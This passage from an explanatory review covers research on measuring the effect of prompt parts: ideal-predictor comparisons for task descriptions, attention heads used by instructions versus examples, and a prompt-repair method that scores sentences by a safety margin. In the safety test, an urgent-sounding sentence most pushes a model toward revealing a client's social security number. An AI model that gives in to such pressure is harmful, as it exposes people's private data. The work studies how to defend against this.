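Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation that the description gives, n is the number of examples and ȳ is their average. If four examples average 450, the prediction should be 504. If the description gives a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, c falls from 36 to 4 and the prediction should be 480.

An ideal predictor gains as much from a description with a standard deviation of 10 as from 34.6 extra examples. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, and each gained less than a third as much. With reasoning, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had nearly the same error as the ideal predictor.

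A model might do well by staying close to the mean in the description, without using the stated standard deviation. To check, Nguyen and colleagues changed the stated standard deviation from 10 to 30 while keeping the descriptions equally accurate. The description's value to an ideal predictor fell from 34.6 examples to 13.7. With reasoning, its value to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B fell to between 11 and 14 examples. This is strong evidence that these models used the meaning of the stated figure. Deleting the whole description could not have provided this evidence. However, the tasks are small and artificial, and real instructions seldom state how precise they are.

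The study also shows why a low ablation score doesn't prove that a model ignored an instruction. The instruction may contain little information about the task, it may plausibly describe a different task, or the examples may already supply the same information. In each case, an ideal predictor would also make little use of the instruction. Only a shortfall from the ideal predictor suggests that the model failed to use the information available to it.

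The value of a description can rise as a prompt gets longer, unlike that of a redundant sentence. Nguyen and colleagues calculated this for an ideal predictor in a regression problem with five unknown coefficients. A very specific description with a 10% chance of describing the wrong task is worth only 4.7 examples when the prompt contains no examples. When the prompt already contains 100, the description is worth 83.5, because the examples help to show whether it applies. Someone who measured its effect in the short prompt would greatly underestimate its effect in the long one.

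### Attention heads for instructions and examples

Even when two prompts lead to the same answer with the same probability, the model may compute it differently. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals can both lead a model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter for each kind of prompt.

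For the prompts with examples, they recorded each head's average output on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, which provide no useful information about the task, and inserted the recorded output of one head at a time. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer. For the prompts with instructions, they did the same but used unrelated text instead of the shuffled examples.

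They compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for each of the two kinds of prompt, over about 50 simple tasks. The two sets shared only 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. These models have hundreds of heads, so two randomly chosen sets of 20 would share less than one on average. The models therefore seem to use partly overlapping mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the heads carry usable information about a task by adding up the recorded outputs of the top heads and inserting the total into a run with no instruction or examples. When the heads were chosen using instructions, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Inserting the totals for instructions and examples together usually worked better than inserting either alone. In some models, inserting the same total twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came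 from a stronger signal rather than from combining different information.

The study covered only small models, and its method can miss a shared mechanism that doesn't show up in individual attention heads. Still, it is evidence of a difference that comparing output probabilities could not reveal, because an instruction and a set of examples could have identical likelihood gains while relying mostly on different heads.

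### Repairing a prompt without knowing the mechanism

Someone editing a prompt may reasonably reply that this matters little, because an ablation already shows what deleting a sentence will do. The result is the same whether the sentence worked through its meaning, its format or an accident of training.

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, apply this approach to safety. They write two fixed responses to a risky request, one that complies with the safety policy and one that violates it. The margin M(x) of a prompt x is the average log-probability per token of the compliant response minus that of the violating response. It is positive when the model favours the compliant one. Each part of the prompt can then have two scores:

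leave-one-out(s) = M(x without s) − M(x)

add-one-in(s) = M(x₀ with s) − M(x₀)

Here x₀ is a minimal prompt that states only the task. A positive leave-one-out score means removing the part makes the prompt safer, and a positive add-one-in score means adding the part makes the prompt safer. The procedure deletes parts whose leave-one-out score exceeds 0.2 and adds candidate sentences whose add-one-in score exceeds 0.15. It keeps the new prompt only if the total margin rises by at least 0.1.

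The two scores can disagree about the same sentence. Leave-one-out measures the sentence's effect when all the other parts of the prompt are present, and add-one-in measures it when none of them are. In a test about a client's social security number, a sentence on handling conflicting instructions was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful on its own. An editor who tested it only in isolation would have left out a useful sentence.

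In the same test, the sentence that expressed urgency did the most to favour disclosure, and a rule against revealing personal information did the most to prevent it. Deleting the urgent sentence, adding a statement of policy and strengthening the protective rules raised the margin by 14.41. That is surprisingly large for an average per token, and it may be a total over whole responses. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 equal probability would have an average surprisal of 11.8 nats, and both responses are ordinary English sentences.

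Tang and colleagues report higher margins in all five of their safety cases, each with five new versions of the request. They used one model with a billion parameters. They selected the edits by their effect on the margin and then judged the repaired prompts by the same measure. They hypothesize that a larger margin leads to safer responses, but they present margins, not counts of unsafe responses. With a repaired prompt, the model might be very unlikely to produce one particular sentence that reveals the number, but still reveal it in other words.

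Tang and colleagues could test the repair behaviourally by having the model write many responses to the original and repaired prompts and counting how many reveal the number. If far fewer do after the repair, the repair works for those requests, whatever happens inside the model. Jiang and colleagues' suppression method passed this kind of test when it raised accuracy on GSM8K, although nobody has established why it did.

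Knowing how part of a prompt affects the output matters more when the prompt will be used with untested inputs. A clinic that reuses one template for thousands of patients needs to know whether "not allergic to penicillin" leads to a different recommendation from "allergic to penicillin". It can find out by running the template with both versions of the sentence on a range of patients. A high ablation score for the allergy sentence wouldn't answer the question, and neither would a list of the attention heads involved.
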